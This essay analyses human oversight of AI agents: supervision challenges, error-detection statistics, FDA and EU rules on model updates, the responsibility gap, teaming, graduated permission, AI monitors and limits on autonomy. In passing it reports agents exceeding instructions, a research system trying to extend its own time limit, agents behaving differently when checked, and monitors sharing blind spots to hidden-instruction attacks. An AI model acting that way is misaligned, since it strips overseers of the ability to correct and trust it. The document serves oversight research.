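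Tsamados and colleagues describe five challenges in supervising systems built on foundation models, which learn from very broad data and can do many tasks. These systems process data too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. They can't identify and report the tasks they are unable to do. Their behaviour isn't deterministic, so supervisors don't know what to expect or what an anomaly would look like. Their complexity makes it hard to design a display that informs people without overwhelming them. Finally, operators can lose their sense of control, and with it some of their sense of responsibility for what the system does.

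Anyone who supervises by experience struggles most when there is no clear anomaly to notice. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to write decision letters of 20 sentences, and each sentence has three acceptable wordings. That allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, acceptable letters, so the fact that an official has never seen a letter like this one is almost no evidence that it is wrong.

But the official can check that a letter gives the right decision, payment and appeal deadline without knowing what a normal letter looks like. People can supervise a system with a vast range of outputs if they can list the properties that a correct output must have. Listing them is harder when the model advises a claimant on what to do next, because the advice could be wrong in ways that nobody thought of.

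Tsamados and colleagues accept that the problem depends on the setting. An organisation can make surprises rarer by limiting the conditions in which the system operates, and someone using a model for creative work may welcome surprises.

Some of their claims about what models can't do are out of date. In the article, submitted in July 2023 and accepted in April 2024, they wrote that foundation models lacked reasoning and planning capabilities and relied heavily on people to prompt them and check their output. By early 2026, Claude Code was planning its own work and asking more questions on harder tasks. This counts against an unqualified claim that such systems can't recognise or communicate their limits, but it doesn't show that they ask whenever they should.

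The claim about unpredictability has held up better, since Anthropic's own agents still sometimes went beyond their instructions in 2026. Better planning may even make individual steps harder to predict, because an agent that plans well can find more ways to reach a goal. Tsamados and colleagues were wrong to expect little planning from these models, or at least soon out of date, but the models' better planning strengthens their worry about supervision.

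### Noticing that a system has got worse

Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, and its supervisor reviews 100 decisions. The chance of finding at least one error rises from 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) to 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Finding an error is therefore weak evidence of the change, because most samples would have contained one even before it. If the supervisor had put the chance of this change at 10%, finding at least one error should raise it to only about 14%.

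The supervisor could wait for more errors before raising the alarm. With only 100 cases, this avoids most false alarms but misses most real changes.

| Cases reviewed | Errors needed to raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of detecting the rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 80% |
| 400 | 8 | 5% | 91% |

A reasonably reliable test takes about 400 cases if the reviewer recognises every error and errors occur independently. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the errors, it takes about 670. Smaller changes take many more cases to detect, about 4,000 for a rise from 1% to 1.5% in a test as reliable as the last one in the table.

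At 20 reviews a day, 400 cases take 20 working days. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, it will make about 400 extra errors in that time. If the provider also updates it every two weeks, the sample will mix versions. A system that learns every day may never stay the same long enough to test this way.

A faster method is to keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and run each new version on them. The software can process 1,000 such cases before it handles any real ones. Because the old and new versions run on the same cases, the supervisor can also see which errors are new, which is what the radiologist needed to know. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling the real work if patients or scanners change, so the hospital would still have to review some current cases.

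### Systems that ask for help

Adaptation can also reduce the need for people to intervene. A lift controller with a fixed program would need somebody to reprogram it before the conference and again afterwards. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* suggests that learning could even let automated systems respond to unexpected situations without much human involvement.

A system that recognises its own limits can direct people's attention to where it is most useful. Endsley wants AI to ask for help when a situation is beyond its abilities. Tsamados and colleagues describe a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build systems that can report how likely they are to succeed under particular conditions.

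Having a person review the cases a system is least confident about could correct far more errors than random checks. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong, and the 500 cases it is least confident about include 200 of those errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors they see would correct 120 of them. If they checked 500 random cases instead, they would see about 15 errors and correct about nine.

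This works only while the system's confidence remains a good guide to its errors. Suppose an update makes it a worse guide, so that the 500 referred cases now include only 50 of the 300 errors. The system still makes as many errors as before, but the number in the 9,500 unchecked cases rises from 100 to 250. The reviewer, who now corrects 30 errors instead of 120, may wrongly conclude that the system has improved.

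To discover this, the organisation has to review a random sample of the cases the system was confident about. By the same standard as before, it would need 500 to 600 cases. A system that refers uncertain cases to people can therefore save a great deal of review, but somebody still has to check whether it refers the right ones.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators try to deal with changes before they reach patients. In the United States, a manufacturer may need a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

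The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan is optional and should have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* covers what will change, whether software or people will make the change, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites.
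- The *modification protocol* covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes what will trigger a performance evaluation and how users will hear about the change.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

In a January 2025 webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that is used with a drug and highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as the share of cancers it detects and the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked both stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model, makes it 20% faster and finds its accuracy statistically equivalent, so no new application is needed. The manufacturer would have to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't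 include that change.

Overall accuracy limits wouldn't have protected the radiologist's patients, because the new version made fewer errors in total. The manufacturer would also have to test groups of scans separately. The update plan for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, requires something similar. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data the developers had kept out of training, and perform no worse than the previous version in particular subgroups. These tests could show that errors had moved from one group to another, but not whether doctors had adjusted their own checking.

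Manufacturers had these plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that about three-quarters of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, and only a third put a notice in the software's interface, where a busy radiologist is more likely to see it than in a revised manual.

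Most medical AI avoids this problem because it doesn't change once in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, says manufacturers generally lock devices once a regulator has authorised them. A supervisor's experience with a locked model stays relevant, but the model's faults also remain, and its accuracy can still decline if the patients change. *AEGIS* adds that gradual decline doesn't count as a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture it. A rise in errors from 1% to 3% could harm many patients without any single failure dramatic enough to report.

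The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, if its provider substantially modifies it. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape what the system learns next. For example, if fraud software learns from investigations, and investigators look only at the claims it flags, the software could keep finding fraud among the same kinds of people because nobody investigates anyone else.

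*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define future changes. A description such as "the model will adapt to local patients" would permit almost any change, far more than a list of measurable limits would. Regulators have some time to clarify this, since the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

Both systems work best for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. The FDA advises manufacturers to include in a plan only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Replacing the foundation model inside a product could alter its behaviour on thousands of tasks, too many for a short list to cover. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan doesn't allow a manufacturer to replace models without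 restriction.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm it causes. Matthias made this argument in 2004, and it has three main premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different actions.
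2. To control a machine, people must be able to predict its behaviour. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can adequately predict a machine that changes its own rules as it operates.

Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the things learning machines do. Matthias also holds that society can't realistically give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He calls the result a *responsibility gap*, which traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

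He uses a candle to explain the ordinary case. If a person burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. He then imagines a robot pet that injures a child after learning to gallop to save battery power. The parents used it as intended, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop.

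The first premise is doubtful if it requires control at the moment of the harm, because people can be responsible through an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is. Here, the manufacturer decided to sell a robot that experiments with its own movements around children. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. It seems central, because we often blame people for the decision to sell or use a machine. But blaming whoever stood nearest to the robot would only make that person a moral crumple zone.

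Matthias also discusses moral and legal responsibility together, although one can exist without the other. A law can require a manufacturer to compensate an injured child without proof that anyone was at fault. This settles who must pay, but not whether anyone deserves blame.

The second premise is too strong, because people can control a system without predicting everything it does. A weak chess player can't predict a strong engine's moves, but can predict that it will win and can decide whether to connect it to an online account. The robot's manufacturer could fit a speed limiter, which would make a collision less dangerous whatever gait the robot learned. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes could have prevented this without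 making the rest of the software predictable. Such limits work only against the kinds of harm somebody has foreseen, so they protect people less well from an agent that can use many tools.

One objection to the third premise, which Matthias anticipates, is that people can predict learning machines statistically. He replies that even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, a particular lift could still make a mistake. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks they know only as frequencies. A surgeon may know that 2% of patients suffer a complication without knowing which patients will. The surgeon still has to answer for operating at that level of risk, and for whether the patient knew about it.

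One of Matthias's own cases, software for diagnosing lung cancer where no specialist is available, supports the objection. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. They couldn't predict which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they foresaw that some would and chose that kind of error over a worse one. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer if the system's limits are known, because society has accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits. That may be right, but people still decided to accept the risk and can be asked to justify it.

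Matthias also expected that useful machines would have to learn during operation. By June 2026, the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, and manufacturers generally lock such devices so that they don't learn during use. A locked neural network is still hard to interpret, but the version that testers study won't change afterwards. Anyone who chooses to let a system keep learning when a locked version would do the job can be responsible for the foreseeable risks of that choice.

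*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* likewise denies that AI necessarily creates a responsibility gap. A narrower version of Matthias's argument survives these objections. A machine may cause a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even after careful testing and with sensible limits in place, and then nobody deserves blame. This can happen without any learning, as Matthias recognises. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars rover because of a sandstorm and the signal delay, we don't blame the technician or anyone else. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, and societies would have to share the cost through insurance or taxes, as they already do for other accidents.

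## Proposed answers: teaming, graduated permission, AI-assisted oversight and limits on autonomy

If a supervisor can't predict an AI agent, follow its work or react in time, either the way they work together or the agent itself has to change. Researchers and companies have proposed four main answers. In *teaming*, people and machines share a task and reallocate roles as they go. *Graduated permission* gives an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, and less wherever a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. In *AI-assisted oversight*, other machines check the agent's work and pass exceptions to people. *Limits on autonomy* rule out agents that people couldn't control.

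The table shows what each answer does with the six assumptions of supervisory control.

| Assumption | Teaming | Graduated permission | AI-assisted oversight | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can divide the work beforehand | Dropped | Kept, with revisions | Kept | Kept |
| The machine is predictable | Kept for agreed actions | Kept | Kept for the checking machine | Kept |
| A person can follow the display | Kept | Kept | Kept only for exceptions | Kept |
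| The person has time to intervene | Kept | Kept only for risky actions | Kept only for exceptions | Kept |
| The machine complies | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The person can take over | Kept | Kept | Kept only for exceptions | Kept |

All four answers assume that the agent will comply. An agent that won't stop when told to is as dangerous in a team as under a supervisor, and a limit on permission does little if the agent can ignore it. More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to a shared set of AI safety priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their guidance on agents calls for stop mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with.

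### From correcting a machine to working with it

Tsamados and colleagues call ordinary supervision *negative control*, because they think the person intervenes only to correct the system. They consider this enough for older automation, but for systems built on foundation models they recommend *positive control*, in which the person contributes throughout and helps shape what the system does.

Suppose a city official and an AI agent are planning the evacuation of a district before a flood. Under negative control, the agent draws up the plan and the official checks it for mistakes. Under positive control, the official tells the agent that one bridge always floods early, the agent proposes two routes that avoid it, and the official picks one. The agent then schedules the buses while the official calls the care homes. If a care home turns out to need wheelchair transport, the official may take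 over the bus scheduling and leave the agent to update the families.

Teaming differs from supervision less than it seems to, because Sheridan's supervisor also plans and teaches, and both shape the machine's work before anything goes wrong. The main difference is that roles in a team can change during the task, so nobody has to divide the work correctly beforehand.

Tsamados and colleagues set four requirements for this kind of control, which they adapted from research on cooperative AI by Dafoe and colleagues.

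- *Shared representations*: the official and the agent have the same understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits. Both know that the agent's map doesn't show private care homes.
- *Communication*: each reports changes that affect the other. The agent reports that its traffic data is an hour old, and the official tells it when they will be away from their desk.
- *Commitment*: each can fix a course of action so that the other can rely on it. Once the buses have left, the agent keeps to the chosen route unless the official agrees to a change.
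- *Conventions*: the team develops habits as it works together. After several exercises, the official can count on the agent to ask before it closes any road near a hospital.

Commitment is the most useful of these for supervising an unpredictable system. Even a supervisor who has no idea what the agent will do in general can know what it should do for the next twenty minutes. The supervisor can then easily notice any departure from the route, which could reveal a malfunction or an attack.

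The other requirements are harder to meet. Tsamados and colleagues think shared representations are probably the most difficult for foundation models, partly because nobody can easily interpret how these models represent the world. Conventions depend on the agent staying much the same from one exercise to the next, so a software update could break a habit that the official still relies on.

### The evidence for teaming

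The idea of a machine teammate dates back to at least the 1990s, according to the National Academies. But O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 empirical studies and found a severe lack of testing in real settings, as Tsamados and colleagues report. Most of the studies used simulations of military command or emergency rescue, or other computer games that require cooperation, and most were short. The short studies can't show whether conventions make an agent easier to control, because conventions take many encounters to develop.

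One experiment described by the National Academies suggests that an automated teammate's habits can also make a team worse. A computer program and two people formed a crew that controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could communicate in restricted English, but it didn't send information its teammates needed until they asked for it, which delayed their work on each target. The people gradually adopted the program's way of working, and coordination broke down across the crew. The same research found that a program that demonstrated good coordination could improve its human teammates' habits.

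This is a reason to test the team as a whole. This program might have passed a language test, but the National Academies observed that good individual performance doesn't guarantee a successful team.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, tried to measure control as well as performance. They ran their experiment in the Netherlands in February 2021, when many people feared that hospitals would run out of beds for Covid patients. The 21 participants had no medical background. Each played a doctor who had to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds available. They first worked alone, and then with an AI agent in three ways, which came in random order:

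- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant made every decision.
- The participant assigned some patients to the agent and decided the rest.
- The participant instructed the agent beforehand, and the agent decided about every patient.

Van den Bosch and colleagues divided meaningful human control into three parts. *Subjective control* was how much participants felt in control and how content they were with the decisions. *Normative control* was the share of decisions that a medical expert judged to comply with ethical guidelines. *Moral control* was how well the decisions matched values the participant had stated earlier, such as whether younger patients should have priority.

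The designs differed clearly only on the measure of normative control. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients between them, and next highest when the agent gave advice. When the agent decided everything, compliance wasn't significantly better than when participants had no agent. More simulated patients also survived under the advisory and divided designs.

According to the article's abstract, people could exercise more control under those two designs. But neither participants' ratings of their own control nor their satisfaction with the decisions differed significantly between designs. To measure moral control, Van den Bosch and colleagues compared participants' stated values with what happened to the patients. They found no relationship, and suspect that their way of asking about values was at fault.

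Compliance is an imperfect measure of control, as they acknowledge, because an agent can follow the guidelines without anybody directing it. People can also depart from a guideline for a good reason, as when some participants sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed free for somebody sicker. Everyone worked alone in the first round, so practice may explain some of the improvement over that round. The comparison between the three agent designs is more reliable.

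Participants felt the least moral burden when the agent decided alone. An employer might welcome this as a reduction in stress, but it could also mean that participants felt less responsible for the outcome.

The divided design provides some evidence in favor of shared work, but it tests little of the theory of teaming. The agent couldn't adjust when participants changed goals, as they did when they started saving beds. It was more like a subordinate with its own list of patients than the agent in the flood example.

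### Objections to the idea of a machine teammate

The National Academies defend the word "teammate" against critics who say a machine can't be one. They argue that the word doesn't imply humanness, since people and animals form good teams. They say a team needs members with different roles who depend on one another to reach a goal, and that designers shouldn't make AI look or act human to achieve this. A stricter definition would require each member to know the goal, know that the others know it, know that they know this, and so on. A rescue dog probably doesn't meet that definition, but its handler can still work with it very well.

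The comparison with dogs answers the objection to the word "teammate", but the word may still lead people to expect a machine to volunteer information as a colleague would. The program in the aircraft experiment failed to do this. The National Academies themselves say it isn't clear whether models of human teams, or of teams with animals, apply to teams with AI.

A more serious objection is that teaming blurs responsibility. If the official and the agent work out the evacuation plan together over an hour, it may be hard to say who decided to send a bus down a flooded road. The National Academies answer that a team can have any structure of control. A pilot and a navigator are a team even though the pilot is in command, so an official can keep the final decision too.

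This shows that teaming and clear authority are compatible, but changing roles makes authority harder to trace. If the agent controlled the buses at 2.05 and the official took over at 2.20, an investigator needs to know which of them held the role when the bus turned. A team whose roles change often should therefore record every handover. As in a self-driving car, a person shouldn't be responsible for a role before they can perform it.

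Another objection is that teaming serves performance more than control. Tsamados and colleagues concede that human control isn't central to research on teaming, which is mostly about how people and machines can complete a task better. They also cite O'Neill and colleagues, who found that the field has no clear variables for judging whether a team's behaviour is socially and legally acceptable. The National Academies mention ethical questions but concentrate on systems that help people achieve their mission.

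Tsamados and colleagues call this a gap in the research rather than a basic incompatibility. They may be right, and the triage experiment is an attempt to fill it. But the experiment's measure of moral control didn't work, so the claim that teaming gives people better control over the ethical side of a decision remains a hypothesis.

Tsamados and colleagues' case for teaming also depends on the technology. If developers moved from foundation models to more predictable and explainable systems, such as ones that combine neural networks with explicit rules, supervisory control might again become the main approach. An organisation can already choose a narrow, predictable system for a particular job and supervise it in the older way. Tsamados and colleagues add that the acceptable risk in some tasks may be so low that an unpredictable system isn't worth using, even with human control.

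### Permission that an agent earns

Under graduated permission, an organisation can relax its approval requirements for an agent as the agent demonstrates reliability, much as a company may let a new employee spend $100 without asking and raise the limit to $1,000 after a good year. The group that met in Singapore recommended that the need for human approval depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

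Singapore's government has published a framework for agents that recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond a boundary the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks entirely.

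ExxonMobil's framework turns this into a procedure that separates what a system is able to do from what it is allowed to do. Zheng and colleagues define five levels of permission according to what a person still contributes.

| Level | Informal name | What the person does | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hands on | Does the work, calling on the agent for single tasks | Complete the task it is given |
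| 2 | Instructions on | Asks for advice and acts on it | Analyse and recommend |
| 3 | Eyes on | Supervises | Act with approval, or where people can reverse or limit the harm |
| 4 | Mind on | Sets goals and limits | Complete whole workflows, including irreversible steps |
| 5 | Mind off | Sets policies | Run operations within those policies |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they may consider. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the company has to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the first three levels.

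A company can expand or reduce an agent's permission to act without changing the agent itself. ExxonMobil lets its system for repairing drilling data act under supervision, but Zheng and colleagues say a company could start by having such a system only give advice. The company could let the system act once it had better tools for undoing the system's mistakes, then limit it to advice again if conditions changed.

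Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on the whole setting. Zheng and colleagues contrast a programming agent, whose changes to stored code people can reverse, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. But a code change is fully reversible only until something depends on it. If the new code goes straight to a live website and leaks customers' addresses, restoring the old code won't make the addresses private again. A company could make more actions reversible by adding a delay between the agent's change and its effect.

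Graduated permission keeps most of the assumptions of supervisory control. It saves people's time by dropping human approval where mistakes do little harm and keeping it elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues report no results on accidents, errors or costs, so their two systems show that a large company can use the procedure but not that it makes systems safer.

### How much a clean record proves

The case for relaxing approval requirements depends on past behaviour predicting future behaviour well. If an agent has a chance *p* of failing on each action, and its actions are independent, the chance that it completes *n* actions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.3% and *n* is 1,000, this chance is about 5%. So after 1,000 actions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* because the upper limit is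 roughly 3 divided by *n*.

An agent that failed on 0.3% of its actions and took 2,000 actions per job would fail about six times per job. The real rate could be far lower, but there is no way to tell from the record.

An organisation can use the earlier rule for when review is worth its cost to work out how long a record it needs. A ten-second review by an engineer cost about 17 cents and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If we cautiously assume the agent's failure rate is at the upper limit, its record justifies dropping the review only when a failure would cost less than the amount in the last column.

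| Actions without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Cost of a failure below which review doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About $410 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About $4,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About $41,000 |

If the stakes are ten times as high, the record must be ten times as long. A reviewer who catches more than 13.6% is also worth keeping for longer, so the figures would be lower for an attentive reviewer.

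These calculations overstate the agent's reliability in several ways. They treat all actions alike, even though 990 of the 1,000 might be reading files and only ten deleting them. After ten deletions without a failure, the true failure rate for deletions could still plausibly be as high as 26%. An organisation should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of action and extend permission only for the kinds the agent has performed often.

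An agent's clean record may also be partly due to its supervisors. If people rejected five dangerous proposals, no harm occurred, but the agent would have caused harm without supervision. The organisation has to count what the agent proposed as well as what it did. If the agent can tell when people are checking its work, this count may not show how it would behave unchecked. When the developer updates the agent, some of the old record no longer applies.

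Conditions can change too. The National Academies describe a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes that matched human specialists in controlled tests. Beede and colleagues found it unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions the tests hadn't revealed. The National Academies also point out that rare events that take a system beyond its limits often come from subtle interactions nobody anticipated. A long record of ordinary operation contains few or no such events.

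Graduated permission works best for mistakes that are frequent and minor, because an organisation can learn how often they happen before they do much harm. An agent's good record can't show that it won't cause a rare disaster. Relaxing approval also gives people less practice at reviewing the agent's work, so an organisation that restores approval after a bad failure may find that nobody remembers how to do it.

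### Machines that check machines

A fast agent takes more actions than a person can carefully review, but another machine can check them all. In AI-assisted oversight, that machine allows each action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code works this way. In the company's experiment, it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An automated checker flags 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, or 198. People then have to review 288 actions instead of 10,000. Reviewing all 10,000 for ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, while reviewing the 288 for five minutes each would take 24 hours.

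If reviewers recognise 80% of the 90 harmful actions flagged to them, they stop 72. The 18 they miss and the 10 that were never flagged get through, which leaves 28 of the original 100. If reviewers instead gave every action ten seconds and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, about 86 would get through. Flagging helps because it directs reviewers' attention to where it is most likely to matter.

Reviewing flagged actions becomes harder to do well as the agent improves. If only ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the checking machine flags nine of them along with about 200 harmless ones. The share of flagged actions that are harmful falls from 31% to 4%, so a reviewer learns to expect a false alarm. People who monitor reliable machines have long faced the same problem. Planted errors could help keep reviewers alert as well as test them.

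### Errors that both machines share

Adding another checking machine seems a cheap way to catch the remaining errors. If each of two machines misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the same actions tend to fool both machines, the second adds much less. When each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

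*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, this is 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent machines. With *ρ* at 1, the second machine catches nothing that the first missed.

Agents and the systems that check them can make the same errors for many reasons. They may run on the same model, or on different models trained on much the same data. A checking system that accepted one fruit fly as representative of a whole group would have approved the laboratory agent's flawed analysis. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may also fool both systems if both read the page.

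A check that works differently from the AI it tests is less likely to fail on the same cases. Zheng and colleagues describe an ExxonMobil advisory system for oil-field engineers that uses AI to interpret reports and fixed tools to test the AI's conclusions, including checks against the laws of physics. A language model might recommend a pump that couldn't move the required amount of fluid, and a calculation would catch this however persuasive the recommendation was. The calculation can't show whether the engineer asked for the right thing, so such tools suit only the parts of a task that somebody can state exactly.

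It also helps if the checking machine doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. The group that met in Singapore recommended independent monitoring for this reason. A checking machine that sees only the user's goal and the proposed command can't be misled by the agent's explanation, but it may misjudge commands that make sense only with it. An organisation can test any combination by planting harmful actions and counting how many get past both machines, which measures their shared errors directly.

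### What is left for people to judge

Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and how readily the monitoring system should flag it. If the system flags more actions, it misses fewer harmful ones but gives people more false alarms. A hospital and a games company would reasonably choose different settings, and neither can work out the right one from the system's accuracy alone.

People also have to judge the exceptions, which are usually harder than the average case. A reviewer who never sees ordinary cases may lose their sense of what is ordinary, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their feel for the plant. Giving reviewers a random sample of the cases that the checking machine passed can reduce this problem and reveal some of what the machine missed.

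People may also be needed for accountability. Refusing a disability benefit may be routine for both the software and the machine that checks it, so neither would refer the case to a person. The system therefore has to refer some cases based on what is at stake for the person affected, even when every machine reaches the same result.

With AI-assisted oversight, people thus don't have to keep up with every action, but they depend on a machine that they also have to supervise. The group in Singapore warned that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and that people there may struggle to verify that oversight. Adding a third machine to monitor the second doesn't remove this problem. At some point, a person has to check a sample of the work without relying on the machines.

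### The case against full autonomy

Instead of finding better ways to supervise very autonomous agents, developers could decline to build them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make this argument. Its authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Their argument has four main premises:

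1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.
2. Risks to people increase as they give up control.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control, which makes some of the worst harms possible.
4. Semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

They conclude that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

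The first premise rests on a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then how to use tools, then which steps to take and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Like other single scales, this one is flawed because a system can move up it without people losing control. A programming agent that runs all its code on an isolated copy of a website, and can't publish anything without permission, would be at the highest level. But it isn't fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' own definition, because it stays within predefined constraints. The definition describes what they oppose better than the scale does. A law based on the scale could ban programming agents that many people already use under tight limits.

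For the second premise, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted these by the value at stake, such as accuracy, privacy or safety, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each value. The risk to accuracy can grow because a mistake by a model that only prints an answer may mislead one reader, while a mistake by an agent that uses each answer to choose its next step can spoil everything that follows. An agent that is right 99% of the time on each step has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps.

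This analysis identifies ways autonomy can cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Mitchell and colleagues also find benefits that grow with autonomy, such as helping a blind person find the way down a busy staircase. And people make mistakes with the control they keep, like the hesitant pilots in Inagaki's takeoff model. The premise is reasonable if it means that autonomy adds risks of its own, but not if it means that taking control away from a person always increases the total risk.

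The third premise is the strongest. A software limit is no protection if the agent can rewrite the software that enforces it. An agent can do this without wanting freedom, as Sakana AI's research system showed when it tried to extend its own time limit. An agent that can change any of its constraints may remove one in the same way, and people could then no longer correct its later mistakes.

The fourth premise is true of only some semi-autonomous systems. Mitchell and colleagues say that the balance depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the nature of the human involvement. If a user approves almost everything a system proposes, the system is under some human control in name but may be little safer than one that never asks for approval. They add that nothing in the philosophy of agency offsets the risk. Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires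 and reasons, which artificial agents aren't known to have, so making a machine more of an agent has no obvious value in itself, and any value has to come from what the machine does for people.

Together, the premises give a good reason not to let an agent alter or escape the limits that people set for it, which is a narrower rule than the paper's title suggests. Most of the disagreement about existing agents is over how much freedom they should have within those limits, and the premises don't settle that.

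Limits on autonomy also assume that people can keep control of AI if they choose to. Bryson (2026) makes this claim in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, a chapter written to help NATO members and partners cooperate on military AI. The claim is more plausible for an agent with restricted access than for one that can rewrite its own restrictions.

### Whether limits only add friction

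Opponents of strict rules reply that mandatory approval slows an agent down without making it safer. Anthropic's experiment lends this objection some support, but Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion doesn't require anyone to approve each action. A limit can instead restrict what the agent can access or damage.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions on a job, and one action in 10,000 causes $50,000 of damage. The company could require an engineer to review every action before it runs, which would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Or it could let the agent work without approval on a copy of the database, with a backup and a spending cap, so that no failure costs more than $500.

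| Arrangement | Average damage per job | Cost of approvals per job |
|---|---|---|
| No approval and no limit | $10,000 | $0 |
| Approval of every action | $8,640 | $333 |
| Damage limited to $500 per failure | $100 | $0 |

In this example, approval by even a poor reviewer saves $1,360 and costs $333, so "friction without safety" is too strong. But limiting the damage an agent can do is worth far more, and it works equally well when reviewers are tired. Such limits also prevent some useful work, a loss the table leaves out. For example, an agent confined to a copy of a database can't repair the live one.

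Limits of this kind work only against damage that someone has thought to limit. A spending cap, for example, won't stop an agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The agent must also be unable to override the limits, for the reason given in Mitchell and colleagues' third premise.

A further difficulty with a rule against *developing* fully autonomous agents is that the customer often decides how much access an agent has. The same model can run inside an isolated copy of a system or with unrestricted access to a company's computers, and a customer could quickly remove sensible limits set by the developer. To be effective, the rule would also have to cover whoever gives the agent its access.
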